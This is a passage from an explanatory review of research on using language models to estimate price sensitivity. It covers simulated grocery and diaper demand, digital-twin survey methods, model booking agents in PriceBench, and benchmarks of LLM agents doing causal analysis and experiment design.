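Fine-tuning on human answers accounted for most of the reduction in error. Describing the design in both training and testing reduced the error further, from 0.134 to 0.113. The description made a much bigger difference when the training data also included the Amazon purchases, which raised the error to 0.233 without the description but only to 0.120 with it.

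Gui and Toubia suggest that stating where the data came from helps the model interpret the effect of price as causal. A simpler possible explanation for the Amazon test is that the description of the design worked as a label for the survey data. The Amazon records began with the same instruction as the plain survey prompts, so the model had little to tell them apart. Even the model trained only on plain prompts had an error of just 0.126 when the final question included the description. A label with no causal meaning, such as a survey number, might have done nearly as well. Comparing such a label with the description would better test whether the model uses the idea of randomisation at all.

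A model that matched the survey perfectly would still only match what people say they would buy. Nobody in the survey had to pay for the groceries, so a seller would need to charge real buyers randomised prices to learn whether their purchases respond to price in the same way.

### Diapers at 25 to 40 cents

In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026, first posted in December 2025) got a much more ordinary demand curve without describing the experiment to the model. They asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents a diaper, while Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents, in steps of one cent. Sun and Zhang collected 1,000 answers at each price.

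Below 30 cents, the model almost always chose Pampers. Pampers' share mostly fell at higher prices, reaching about one half at 34 cents. It rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents, which Sun and Zhang think may have to do with round numbers.

The choice of model can't explain why the diaper results differ from the grocery results, since Kong and colleagues also got the rise and fall in grocery demand from GPT-4o. One difference is that the diaper prompt states the rival's price, so the model doesn't have to guess it. Sun and Zhang mention Gui and Toubia's warning about ambiguity and say that the rival's price and the detailed context reduce the problem. They also chose prices close to those GPT-4o had given as typical for the two brands. None was low enough to suggest a mistake or a damaged product, whereas the rise in grocery demand occurred at unusually low prices.

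Demand for Coca-Cola became a step when the prompt stated the rival's price, and there are signs of the same effect here. Sun and Zhang added descriptions of both brands because, without them, the model tended to simply compare the two prices. Even with the descriptions, the estimated price coefficient is −0.463 per cent of price, so each extra cent cuts the odds of choosing Pampers over Huggies by about 37 per cent. By the logit formula from the car study, the elasticity at 34 cents is about −0.463 × 34 × 0.5, or roughly −8, which means a one per cent price rise would reduce Pampers' sales by about 8 per cent. Buyers choosing between two similar brands may well be very sensitive to price, but the study has no human answers to check this figure against.

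Sun and Zhang wanted to measure the model's own price response with fewer answers, so they recorded the probability it assigned to each brand at the word that settled the answer, instead of counting its choices. Their method needed 5 answers per price, rather than 93, to get within 10 per cent of the model's true price coefficient with 95 per cent confidence. With enough answers, both methods give the same coefficient, but collecting more doesn't bring either method closer to the behaviour of parents buying diapers.

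### Using simulated answers alongside real ones

Lu and colleagues use simulated answers as clues rather than as substitutes for human answers. Their *digital twins* simulate individual people based on their earlier survey answers. In the pricing survey, the twins bought 30 per cent of the time, while the people they represented bought 44 per cent of the time. Adding the twins' answers to the human data would therefore bias the results.

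Lu and colleagues collect real answers from a random part of the sample, learn how these relate to the twins' answers, and use the twins to help predict the missing human answers. A twin that nearly always answers no can still be useful if the person is more likely to buy in the rare cases where it answers yes. Lu and colleagues prove that, with a random sample and enough data, their method is never less precise than using the human answers alone, however biased the twins are. The estimated price effect still comes from people who saw randomised prices.

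Adjusting simulated demand to match ordinary sales records is riskier. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) asks a model how likely various invented customers are to buy a fashion product, then fits the combined answers to online sales from H&M. The model receives all the candidate prices in one prompt, which should make clear that only the price changes. But if H&M discounts clothes that sell slowly, as Zalando does, fitting the answers to its sales could reintroduce the confounding.

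### When the model is the buyer

Matching human answers matters less when a language model does the shopping itself. *PriceBench* (2026) tested 28 models as booking agents. Most became less likely to choose an option as its price rose, but several, most clearly GPT-5.4 Nano, became more likely to choose it as the price rose through the lower part of the range. *PriceBench* interprets this as the models taking a higher price as a sign of quality.

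For a hotel that receives bookings from such an agent, this upward slope is a causal effect, so raising a very low price would bring in more bookings. The slope is an error only if someone uses the model to predict what people would do.

### Current models as analysts

The replications of the grocery study used models from 2024 and 2025. Most evidence on models from late 2026 comes from a different task, in which the model analyses data from a system it isn't part of.

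Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, come closest to studying pricing. They gave a language-model agent data on products and market shares and let it write code to predict the shares. In simulated markets, the agent recovered both shares and price elasticities better than three standard logit models did, but these simulations had no hidden demand, so they don't test for confounding. The agent also predicted shares better in a real cereal market, where the true elasticities are unknown. Good share predictions are weak evidence of accurate elasticities, since two of the logit models fitted the simulated shares better than the simplest one did without giving more accurate elasticities.

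Other tests include hidden confounders but aren't about prices. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives agents a story, a table of simulated data and a question about cause and effect. If the effect isn't identified, the agent should decline to answer. On the questions marked simply right or wrong, which include all those where the effect isn't identified, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent in an exam modelled on real datasets and 90 per cent in a harder one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79 and 65 per cent.

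The most common reasoning error was claiming, usually because the data included an instrument, that an effect was identified when it wasn't. Some of these answers may be more defensible than the scores suggest. Identification in the exam depends only on the causal diagram, while economists since Wright have combined instruments with assumptions about the shape of demand. However, the exam is easier than real work in one respect, because its stories can mention a cause that is missing from the data. In one story, soil permeability is described as affecting both irrigation and erosion but not being recorded, whereas a hotel's price records don't indicate that trade fairs are missing.

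Agents that can run experiments don't need such a note. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a description of a failing system, such as a greenhouse, and allows it 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change. In one type of problem, the records point in the wrong direction, as the hotel's do. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 38 per cent of these systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 39 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 56 per cent, although the two GPT figures come from only six systems, each attempted three times.

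These scores probably understate how often the models found the right direction, because a repair counted only if it achieved at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement. Across all types of problem, the strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so they had more trouble choosing experiments than acting on the results.
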